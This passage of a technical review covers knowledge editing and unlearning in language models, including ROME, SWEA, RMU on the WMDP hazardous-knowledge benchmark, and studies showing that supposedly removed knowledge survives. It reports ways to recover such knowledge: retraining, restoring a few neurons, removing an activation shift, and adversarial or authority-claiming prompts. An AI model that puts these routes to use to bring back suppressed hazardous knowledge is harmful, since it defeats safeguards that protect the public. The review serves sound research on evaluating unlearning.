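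They then measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing result for that fact at that layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

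These figures need care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues obtained similar results when they scored edits on reworded prompts and on neighbouring subjects. They also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including making the model less likely to give a known fact. Across all of these, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. The result for suppressing facts matters most for unlearning, since one would expect a fact's location to be especially useful for removing it.

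Editing experiments suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to. A large enough vector from one layer can then override the contributions of five or ten others. Tracing therefore measures where information about the answer is present while the model runs, while editing measures where an intervention can change the answer.

Causal tracing can still help with editing. It drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The experiments covered only models of up to 6 billion parameters and only their MLP layers, so they don't compare MLP layers with embeddings or attention.

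### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues argued that a model stores a fact in about two to five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. To find them, they gradually raised each neuron's activity from zero to its normal level and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. Switching off the neurons with the largest effects made that answer less likely.

Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). In the language model BERT, they found one neuron for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". The search identified the plural neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. By the standards of the original work, grammatical number was as localized as a fact, and its neurons were in the same upper layers as those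 for facts.

Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word often appears before plural nouns but doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off these neurons also rarely changed which determiner BERT preferred. In one set of sentences, its preference for the right determiner fell only from 100% to 94.8%.

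Editing facts through such neurons is similarly unreliable. Niu and colleagues cite success rates from 1.66% to 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset. When Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the original for 28.7% of prompts, up from 22.2% before any edit. These neurons influence the answer, but the rest of the network usually determines which answer is more probable.

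Niu and colleagues also gave ROME two harder tests, checking whether edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms. After one edit, GPT-2 XL gave Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Larger tests showed the same weakness. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use, which they do not count as knowledge.

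That conclusion depends partly on how strictly we define knowledge. Meng and colleagues had already noted that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, so the failure with Rome doesn't show that the edited layer lacks facts. It may just store them in one direction. The toothache example is stronger evidence, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" reach the MLP layer through different embeddings and produce different keys, and ROME had attached the new answer to only one of them.

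Work by Hase and colleagues and by Niu and colleagues shows that we can't infer whether a fact was originally stored at some place in a network from whether an edit there succeeds.

### Editing a model with only artificial facts

Researchers can't list everything a real language model learned in training. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, avoided this problem by training a small model only on invented facts. The model had 31 million parameters and six blocks of attention and MLP layers, and it learned six facts about each of 120,000 subjects with 95% accuracy. They then compared ROME with fine-tuning, which is further training on the new fact mixed with examples of facts that should stay the same.

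Fine-tuning a single MLP or attention layer could change one fact or ten while the model kept its accuracy on other facts. Fine-tuning any combination of two or more blocks also worked. ROME needed to edit the first block, and it failed in about 5% of cases on this dataset. The facts were stored in the same places in all these experiments, so the difference in the best place to edit must come from the editing methods. Causal tracing identified the first block at the subject's position, which was the right block for ROME to edit, but it gave little sign that fine-tuning the last block would best preserve other facts.

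Iofinova and Alistarh also built datasets in which one fact implied another. In the first, the answer to one question determined the answer to a second. ROME always changed the first answer, but the second changed only 90% of the time. Another dataset contained facts related in the same way as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing where Mary worked almost never changed where she lived.

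The most worrying result for unlearning came from training the model to give the same answer to one question for every subject, in effect forgetting the real answers. After fine-tuning of all the weights, the model gave that answer almost every time. But in the dataset with linked answers, it still answered the second question correctly, so anyone could work out the real answer to the first. LoRA, which restricts updates to fewer independent directions, removed more of the linked answers.

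The model is tiny, and its facts are much more uniform than real ones. The experiments also compared only the attention and MLP layers. Training the embeddings alone would be useful too, but many subjects share most of the tokens in their names, so it would be hard to change one subject without affecting others.

### Editing through the subject's embeddings

If successful edits revealed where facts were stored, SWEA would be strong evidence for the embeddings. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SWEA*, edit a fact by adding vectors to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, before any layer processes them. The method works as follows:

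1. Search for vectors $e$ that make the model give the new answer when added to the subject's embeddings. As in ROME, random openings help the edit work in different texts, and a penalty limits other changes.
2. Find the positions in the subject's embeddings that contribute most to the old answer. The search resembles the one for knowledge neurons, but it examines the numbers in the embeddings.
3. Subtract a multiple of the original embedding at those positions. With $x$ for the subject's embeddings, $\gamma$ for the size of the subtraction and $M$ for a mask that is 1 at the chosen positions and 0 elsewhere, the final vectors are

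$$e_{\text{edit}} = e - \gamma\, M \odot x$$

4. Store these vectors in a separate table under the subject's exact sequence of tokens. When that sequence appears in a prompt, add the vectors to its embeddings.

The table below compares SWEA with MEMIT after 10,000 edits. All figures are percentages. "Other" means similar subjects in CounterFact and unrelated questions in zsRE, a set of questions about real facts. CounterFact checks only whether one answer is more probable than another, while zsRE requires the right answer to be the model's top prediction.

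| Model and method | CounterFact: new answer | CounterFact: reworded | CounterFact: other | zsRE: new answer | zsRE: reworded | zsRE: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 26.4 | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 92.7 | 86.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-J, SWEA | 99.6 | 98.3 | 79.0 | 96.0 | 89.7 | 26.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, unedited | 14.8 | 15.0 | 82.4 | 11.5 | 11.1 | 13.3 |
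| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 81.5 | 55.4 | 78.3 | 45.6 | 40.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, SWEA | 98.4 | 93.5 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 44.0 | 13.3 |

SWEA did better than MEMIT on nearly every measure. Part of its advantage comes from the table, which matches each subject exactly, while an edit to an MLP layer matches its subject less precisely, by vector similarity. SWEA therefore changes the model's behavior, and can reduce its accuracy, only on prompts that contain an edited name.

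SWEA never changes the model's weights, so deleting the table would restore all 10,000 original answers. The experiment therefore shows that the input to the first layer can control a model's answers to factual questions even when all the original facts are still in place, but it doesn't show that the embeddings contained those facts.

The subtraction in the third step can't show whether an embedding stores a fact or only part of a key that later layers use to recognize the subject. Li and colleagues assume that certain positions in an embedding correspond to particular facts, but a position would score highly in their search in either case. Leaving out the subtraction made little difference in Llama-2, where the average score on a test of reasoning with edited facts fell from 0.60 to 0.58 on one set of questions and from 0.43 to 0.42 on another. For GPT-J, Li and colleagues report a larger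 drop on the first set, from 0.64 to 0.53. However, all the scores listed without subtraction are identical to those listed for MEMIT, so they may have been copied by mistake.

SWEA is less successful than MEMIT at leaving other facts about the same subject unchanged. In GPT-J, SWEA scored 0.41 and 0.29 on the two sets of questions, while MEMIT scored 0.48 and 0.33. The gap was wider in Llama-2, where SWEA scored 0.55 and 0.37 and MEMIT scored 0.67 and 0.56. Li and colleagues suggest that the search for $e$ brings in unintended knowledge. Edits would likely affect other facts if the subject's embeddings served largely as a key, since changing a key affects everything that later layers look up with it. The same would happen if the embeddings stored many facts in overlapping directions.

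SWEA computes each subject's vectors separately, so its high scores could come from thousands of unrelated adjustments. Applying one country's adjustment to other countries, as suggested earlier for STEM's rows, would be more informative here too.

### Old answers that return after an edit

An edited model can also return to its original answer while the edit is still in place. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In one example, they edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The model named Trump when asked directly, but named Biden when the prompt first asked whether he was the president.

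The researchers tested seven editing methods with three kinds of opening that mention the old answer: a Wikipedia summary of it, the answer repeated, and a question like the one about Biden. On Llama-3, ROME and MEMIT had a 100% success rate with ordinary prompts, but with these openings the old answer returned in 38–62% of cases for ROME and 37–53% for MEMIT, depending on the opening. These rates probably overstate how often this would happen with randomly chosen facts, because the researchers built their test set from cases where the problem had occurred.

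The formula for ROME suggests one reason. When a subject produces a key $k$ that differs from $k_*$, the edited layer's output is

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction measures how strongly the edit takes effect. Text before the subject can alter the key, because attention mixes earlier tokens into the subject's vector. If the fraction falls to 0.4 and $Wk$ is still the vector for Paris, the output in the earlier example would be (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 0) = (0.2, 0), which favours Paris over Lyon. Xie and colleagues found that the openings made the new answer harder to read from the subject's last token in early layers, but the old answer didn't become prominent there. A weakened edit is therefore only part of the explanation.

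Xie and colleagues traced the old answer to attention in later layers. At the last position, MLP layers tended to make it less prominent, while certain attention heads made it much more prominent. In the version of Llama-3 edited with ROME, switching off these heads lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely, so other parts of the network must also have supported it. They then split the heads' output matrices into simpler components and found that a small share of these accounted for much of the effect. A similar analysis of a smaller Llama model after unlearning also pointed to particular heads.

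Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads contain the original knowledge. This is plausible given the earlier finding that some heads map subjects directly to their attributes. A simpler explanation is that the heads may be copying the old answer from the prompt, since every opening contains it. Researchers could test this by asking the edited model "Is Berlin the capital of France?" before asking for the capital. Copying would explain much of the result if the same heads then promoted "Berlin", but if they promoted only "Paris", they would more likely be drawing on stored knowledge.

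### Edits keyed to particular embeddings

Baser and colleagues found that edits tested on one tokenization often fail when the same text is split into other tokens. Different tokens have different embedding rows, so the layers above receive different vectors. ROME and MEMIT attach the new answer to a key built from the usual tokens, and other tokens may produce a key that barely triggers the edit. The model can then still retrieve the original fact, because the edit left much of what supported the old answer unchanged.

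SWEA depends on exact tokens even more directly. If a name isn't in its table, SWEA leaves the embeddings unchanged and the model gives its original answer. Li and colleagues say the method would need a list of aliases to recognize a subject's other names. Yet they report scores of 0.81 to 1.0 on questions that use aliases, perhaps because many of those aliases contain the name in the table. A country's name in another language usually doesn't contain that name, so an edit for "France" wouldn't apply to "Frankreich" unless someone had added it.

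## What remains after unlearning that targets MLP layers

Old answers can also return after unlearning, much as they did after the edits that Xie and colleagues tested. When a method has changed only a few MLP layers, the answers may come from the unchanged embeddings. They may also come from the MLP layers, since a method can change how these layers behave without removing what they store.

### How RMU works

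Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is the standard method of this type. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with the test that most later work uses. WMDP has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous information, such as research techniques that someone would need to learn first, so that the benchmark doesn't publish the dangerous information itself.

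RMU doesn't teach the model wrong answers. It tries to make the model's internal vectors useless whenever the model reads hazardous text:

1. Choose a layer $\ell$ and a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, which stays the same throughout.
2. Give the model hazardous text, such as the biology papers behind the WMDP questions. Penalize the distance between each token's vector after layer $\ell$ and the target $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where $c$ sets the target's length:

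$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \text{average over tokens } t \text{ of } \; \|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2$$

3. Give the model harmless Wikipedia text, and penalize any change from the vectors of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \text{average over tokens } t \text{ of } \; \|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\|^2$$

4. Adjust the weights to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much the harmless text counts.

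RMU changes only layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, which *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes as a localized window of MLP layers. By default, RMU's public code trains one matrix in each layer, the MLP output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. In a model such as Zephyr-7B, these three matrices hold about 2.4% of the weights. The embeddings, the attention heads and the other 29 MLP layers keep their original values.

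A random target works, according to Li, Pan and colleagues, because later layers have trouble processing vectors that are much longer than usual. If the forget loss reached zero, every token of every hazardous text would have the same vector, and later layers couldn't tell one virus from another. But RMU can get most of the way there without erasing anything. Suppose $x$ is a token's original vector, at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$, and the changed layers simply add $c\,\mathbf{u}$ to it. The token's forget loss then falls from

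$$\|x - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + c^2 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \|x + c\,\mathbf{u} - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 = \|x\|^2$$

If $c$ is ten times the length of $x$, this is a drop from 101 units to 1. Adding one fixed vector to all hazardous text therefore achieves 99% of the possible reduction while leaving $x$ intact. Later layers rescale their input to a standard length, so they receive $x$ at about a tenth of its usual strength.

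Real RMU models seem to behave roughly like this. In *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) found that the method mostly fills the residual stream with "junk" on hazardous text. When they removed the junk, the model mostly became coherent again.

### What RMU does to test scores

By the usual measure, RMU is a success. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after unlearning, where guessing would score 25%.

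| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Of three older methods, the most effective on the biology questions only brought Zephyr's accuracy down to 43.8%, and it lowered the model's MMLU score by seven points. RMU's MMLU losses were small overall but large on virology and computer security, the topics closest to the hazardous material, so RMU was less precise than it looks from the overall score.

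Li, Pan and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge was only hidden. They trained linear probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, and at every layer the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They then ran an automated search for prompts that would make the model answer. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps and failed on the unlearned version after 2,500, but they tried it on only two questions. They took the probe results as a sign that RMU does more than hide knowledge, but acknowledged that a method that changes only three layers may hide knowledge more than it removes it.

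The probes are weak evidence here because they read the model's vectors on the kind of text where RMU distorts them. A fact can remain in the weights without appearing in those vectors. Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes fail on RMU models from which other researchers have still elicited hazardous answers.

### Other targets and other layers

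CRISP, which Tomer Ashuach and colleagues introduced in 2025, is more selective about what it suppresses. It uses sparse autoencoders to split the model's internal vectors into components and picks out those that are active on hazardous text but rarely on similar harmless text. It then trains the model so that hazardous text no longer activates them. Like RMU, CRISP makes a lasting change to weights inside the layers and leaves the embedding matrix unchanged. It targets a set of recognizable concepts instead of a random direction, but a component can stop activating while the weights that supplied its content stay intact.

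The choice of layers also affects the result. In *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Dosajh and Sanghi (2025) applied a variant of RMU to a 16-layer OLMo model that had memorized stories, real documents and invented biographies with details such as phone numbers. They tried every run of three consecutive layers, from 0–2 up to 13–15. Layers 12–14 scored best overall, and Dosajh and Sanghi concluded that factual details are easier to unlearn from later layers than from the early layers targeted when unlearning hazardous knowledge.

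That conclusion depends heavily on the privacy part of the score, which tests whether an observer can tell that the forgotten texts were in the training data. Layers 12–14 scored 0.835 on it, against 0.357 for layers 5–7. Layers 5–7 did better at forgetting the right texts and keeping the others (0.637 against 0.565). So the best place to intervene depends on what the researchers measure, much as it did in the editing experiments by Hase and colleagues, and it gives little evidence about where the phone numbers were stored.

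### Training on some facts and testing others

A relearning test can show that knowledge survived unlearning, but in most versions the training text may itself teach the model some of the answers. For example, an unlearned model trained on a few paragraphs about Harry Potter may then answer questions using facts from those paragraphs. Measuring how quickly the model relearns doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how quickly a model that had lost the knowledge would learn it.

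Deeb and Roger started from a stricter definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949 and a model learned that date instead. If unlearning had removed the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which date the model had originally learned. With $Y$ for the right answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is

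$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so they approximated it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Train the unlearned model on the right answers to four fifths of the questions.
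4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The training can reverse a general tendency to withhold or garble answers of this type, but it provides no information about the facts in the test. If the model answers the remaining questions correctly after this training, its weights must still have contained those facts.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into categories with little overlap, and WMDP questions, with those that shared information removed. Each test set had 157 questions. The researchers compared RMU with gradient difference, which makes the text to be forgotten less probable while training normally on other text, and with a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts and multiple-choice questions to test them, and allowed accuracy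 on other material to fall by at most 5%.

They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of facts. Even when RMU was strengthened until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

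Retraining the original model as well was a good precaution, because practice with multiple-choice questions can improve any model's score. The rate doesn't adjust for guessing, however. Suppose the original model scores 70%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of 61.6%, but a model that knew nothing would score 25%, which already counts as a rate of 36%. Measured from the guessing level, the unlearned model has recovered

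$$\frac{61.6 - 25}{70 - 25} \approx 81\%$$

of the original's advantage. That is lower than 88% but still most of it.

Deeb and Roger got a different result with a fourth set of facts, the random birth years of invented people, which they taught to the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about what complete removal would produce.

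Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be much easier to remove than facts from a model's original training, possibly because a short period of fine-tuning makes a relatively shallow change that another short period can undo. Many unlearning tests use invented facts added by fine-tuning because researchers can control them. These tests may overstate how well a method would remove real hazardous knowledge.

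The retraining test can show that facts survived unlearning, but not that they were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it can't be used for a skill such as programming.

### Changing the layers that look facts up

If unlearning fails because it changes the wrong weights, a better choice of weights should make the result last longer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) tested this by comparing two ways of choosing which weights to change. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, selects components by their effect on the final answer. The other method selects the MLP layers that look up facts about the subject, even though these layers don't write the answer themselves.

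For their main task, they used the athletes from Google DeepMind's study of factual recall. They trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the model's vectors and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then trained the selected weights so that the model would name a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes and the correct sport for the rest. Both approaches changed the same number of weights. The results are averages over Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

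To measure how much of the forgotten information returned, they followed Deeb and Roger's design, retraining each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. As much as 63% returned after edits placed by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers.

Two further tests support this. When the researchers asked multiple-choice questions about the edited athletes, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over to a meaningful extent. They also trained probes on unedited athletes and applied them to the edited ones. When output tracing was used to choose where to edit, the models learned to give a false answer, such as "baseball" for a basketball player, but the probes could still read the true sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy.

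The relearning figures come from a narrow test, in which half of the 16 athletes is only eight people. There are only three sports, so guessing would be right about a third of the time, and it is hard to say whether 20% reflects any surviving knowledge. The other tasks didn't help. When the researchers changed a whole sport, relearning was too easy, since a model retrained on half of the basketball players could infer that the rest played basketball too. The edited CounterFact facts didn't return under any method, so the choice of weights made no measurable difference to relearning on that dataset.

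This is compatible with the finding by Hase and colleagues that causal tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Guo and colleagues confirm that result. In their experiments, edits placed by output tracing often did no better than training the whole model. They attribute this to output tracing's tendency to pick late components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, so changing those components blocks one way of expressing the fact but leaves other ways available.

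### Traces left in the weights

Yihuai Hong and colleagues (2024) looked for surviving knowledge directly by searching MLP layers for concept vectors, single value vectors that promote many words connected with one subject, such as Harry Potter. If unlearning had removed the subject, these vectors should have changed. According to Guo and colleagues' summary of the study, existing methods failed to remove this residual knowledge, which people could then exploit. Hong and colleagues also tried targeting the MLP layers that contained the traces, but found no method that removed the traces unless their exact locations were specified in advance.

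In a language model, a vector that promotes "Hogwarts" and "wizard" is evidence of knowledge about Harry Potter, but not a complete record of it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided this uncertainty by using networks small enough to read in full. Each network had two layers and learned a logical rule, such as answering yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or if 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on, and so on. Each such group of inputs is called a clause and represents a concept. Some first-layer neurons have large positive weights on the inputs of a particular clause, so researchers can tell from the weights whether the network still encodes it.

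They made the networks forget one clause in three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on it. The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on it, then shifts the original network's weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one using only harmless data. They tuned each method so that the network no longer recognized the clause but still recognized the others. Then they retrained the networks and counted how many recognized the forgotten clause at least 80% of the time within 60 passes through the data.

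| Method | Distance from original weights | Recovered after training on the lost clause | Recovered after training on other clauses only | Recovered after training on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The distance is 0 if the weights point in the same direction as before and about 1 if the old and new directions are unrelated. After gradient ascent, the weights that encoded the lost clause had barely changed, but the change was enough to lower the network's response below the threshold for outputting yes. Training on completely different clauses often raised the response back above that threshold.

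The distilled networks behaved as if the clause was gone. They had learned a new arrangement of weights based on the other clauses, and they recovered the lost one only when they were trained on it alone, not when it was just part of the training data. In this respect, distillation resembles filtering the data before training.

Kodama and colleagues also tested whether the networks recovered by reversing the changes made during unlearning or by chance. For each neuron and clause, they measured what share of the change during retraining, $d_f$, lay along the same line as the change during unlearning, $d_0$. In the main experiment with task vectors, this share averaged between 0.91 and 1.00. A random change would average about 0.42 for a clause with four inputs. They conclude that retraining tends to restore the original encoding.

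The evidence for that last step is less conclusive than it looks. The share doesn't distinguish a move back towards the original weights from a move further away. It was also close to 1 for the clauses nobody had tried to remove. The inputs of a clause all play the same role, so their weights may tend to rise and fall together, which would put any two changes on nearly the same line. The recovery itself doesn't depend on this argument.

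### Two ways of hiding an answer

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for similar effects in full-sized language models. They compared each neuron in publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity material in WMDP with its counterpart in the original model. They found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) gives detailed figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*.

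The researchers tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 questions. In the usual test, a model sees four options and picks A, B, C or D, and some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probability that each model gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

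The study describes two ways unlearning can have this effect. One works like a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular kind of input triggers. When the model reads text about cybersecurity, a disturbance spreads through its internal vectors and disrupts its computation. The methods that score best on the usual test work this way. RMU's "junk" fits the description, since it also appears mainly on hazardous text.

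The other way, used by gradient ascent and three related methods (NPO, SimNPO and TAR), is to block the answer just before the output. The right answer becomes prominent partway through the network and then drops away in the last layers. According to 新智元, unlearning amplified a group of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically by 3 to 50 times, and by several hundred times with TAR.

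The researchers tested both accounts by reversing the changes. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the model's vectors on cybersecurity text mainly in one direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

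These last figures suggest that the count of 14 models is too low. A model that ranked the right answer first for only 32–47% of questions would probably not be among the 14, yet it still had most of the answers. Comparing answer probabilities can reveal knowledge that is blocked at the output, but it works less well when a disturbance has scrambled the computation leading to the output. So the other nine models may not have forgotten.

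### How the question affects the result

Microsoft Research found a similar gap without looking inside the models. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes models that seem to have forgotten information on standard tests but reveal it when researchers change the questions and use strategic prompts. The work used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors that a model first learns through fine-tuning.

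*AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), describes tests of six unlearning methods. Four, including RMU, change the model's weights, and the other two change only the prompt. Adversarial prompts retrieved the target information in 72.8–84.3% of attempts against the four that change weights, compared with 87.5% with no unlearning. Prompts that claimed special authority worked best, with an average of 86.6%.

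Some answers are easy to guess, so these figures would be easier to interpret alongside results from a model that had never learned about the authors. The small difference from the model without unlearning is still striking, particularly since nobody retrained anything. It is also surprising given that birthdays became hard to recover after two of the methods that Deeb and Roger tried. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but facts learned by fine-tuning are evidently not always easy to remove.

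Questions in seven other languages retrieved the information in only 33 of 1,116 attempts, or about 3%. Unlearning may not be the reason, because the model had presumably learned the facts in English and might have struggled to give them in another language even before unlearning. Checking this would require the model's earlier rate on the same questions.

Multiple-choice prompts were the least effective form of attack, with success rates of 45–70%. Suslik and colleagues found the opposite, that concept erasure had more trouble passing multiple-choice tests than open questions. The disagreement probably has several causes:

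- **Guessing.** If there are four options, a model that knows nothing is right 25% of the time, but its rate on an open question is close to zero. A rate of 45–70% is then equivalent to knowing 27–60% of the answers and guessing the rest.
- **What the method trained against.** Gradient difference trained on ordinary sentences may make a certain sentence improbable without affecting the model's ability to recognize the same fact in a list.
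- **The letters.** A model that answers "A" to everything scores about 25% on WMDP. It has lost the ability to match answers to letters, or the tendency to do so, but may still know every answer.
- **The amount of help.** A list of options shows the model the right answer, so it needs only to recognize it. An open question with a carefully worded prompt offers a different kind of help, which may be greater or smaller.

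The problem with answer letters is most serious for hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That inference is reasonable for a model that nobody has tampered with, but it is much weaker after unlearning, because training has suppressed the behaviour that the score measures. Researchers still rely on the score. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) judges a new method mainly by its multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP and MMLU.

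Recovered scores can also be misleading. A model may pick the right multiple-choice letters again but still write nonsense when asked to explain, which makes it of little use to an attacker. Ranking whole answers by probability can favour an option because of its length or wording. A convincing test would combine several formats with open-ended answers and put the same questions to a model that never learned the material.

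### Where the surviving knowledge is

Most of these studies show that knowledge survived, but not where it survived. The Microsoft researchers only asked the model questions, so their results would look the same whether the facts were in the embeddings, the attention heads or the MLP layers. Deeb and Roger's main experiments don't locate the facts either, because retraining could have restored a fact by changing weights far from where the model stored it.

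In their work, though, at least 88% of the original accuracy came back even after unlearning with gradient difference, which isn't limited to a few layers as RMU is. Leaving most of the network alone therefore can't be the only reason that knowledge survives.

The other clue comes from a model built to hide facts. Deeb and Roger froze the second half of a model's layers and taught the model random birthdays until it knew 98% of them. Then they froze the first half instead and unlearned some of the birthdays in the second. Accuracy on these fell to 35%, compared with 82% for the birthdays that the model was meant to keep. After retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays, accuracy on the other forgotten ones rose to 83%, because the facts were still in the lower part of the network. RMU could leave facts behind in the same way, since it changes three layers and any layer may hold part of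 the answer. However, the experiment doesn't distinguish facts stored in the lower layers from facts stored in the embeddings beneath them.

The small networks studied by Kodama and colleagues have no learned embeddings or attention. Their inputs are binary, so the clause that was supposed to be forgotten could survive only in the two layers of weights, and it did survive there. Unlearning can therefore fail even without learned embeddings, though a trained language model might also retain facts in its embeddings.

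Hong and colleagues give the most direct evidence from real language models, because their concept vectors are part of the MLP weights. They show that readable traces remained in those weights after unlearning. How much each trace contributes to the model's answers is a separate question. Because they searched only the MLP layers, they could not have found traces in the embeddings.

In the experiments with restored neurons, returning a few dozen MLP neurons to their earlier state brings back the right answer. More likely than not, the altered neurons contained the block rather than the answer, and the facts are spread over the rest of the network. Many of these neurons are active on all kinds of text, and Shone and Dunlap had found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get even one fact wrong. For methods that block the output, the right answer appears before the last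 layers, so the information must come from somewhere below them, which could be MLP layers, attention heads, embeddings or a combination.

Guo and colleagues come closest to testing where the surviving information is stored. With the same number of weights changed in each case, retraining recovered much less when those weights were in the fact-lookup layers. This suggests that the lookup layers supplied much of what survived the other edits. The evidence is inconclusive because these layers come early, so a strong enough edit there affects everything that later layers receive. It might override information from the embeddings before anything else can use it, and retraining on a few athletes might not be enough to undo that. The researchers considered editing only attention and MLP matrices, so they didn't measure what changing the embedding matrix would have added.

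Much of the surviving knowledge is probably in the MLP layers. RMU leaves 29 of Zephyr's 32 MLP layers unchanged, and other methods leave traces of the knowledge in MLP weights. In a network with no learned embeddings, changing the direction of the weights by less than 1% was enough to hide a concept. Unlearning that targets MLP layers can therefore leave most of what they contain intact.

The embeddings could still account for some of the knowledge that comes back, since none of these studies changed them separately. To measure their contribution, Suslik and colleagues took methods such as RMU and CRISP, altered the embeddings of the relevant tokens as well, and checked whether less knowledge came back.

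## Removing a concept from the embedding matrix

EMBER (EMBedding ERasure), a method by Suslik and colleagues, finds a component that the embeddings of a concept's tokens share and subtracts it from each of them. EMBER overwrites rows of the input embedding matrix, whereas SWEA, which also changes answers through the embeddings, keeps its changes in a separate table. A developer can use EMBER alone or with a method that changes MLP layers.

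### How EMBER works

To erase a concept such as Harry Potter, EMBER takes four steps:

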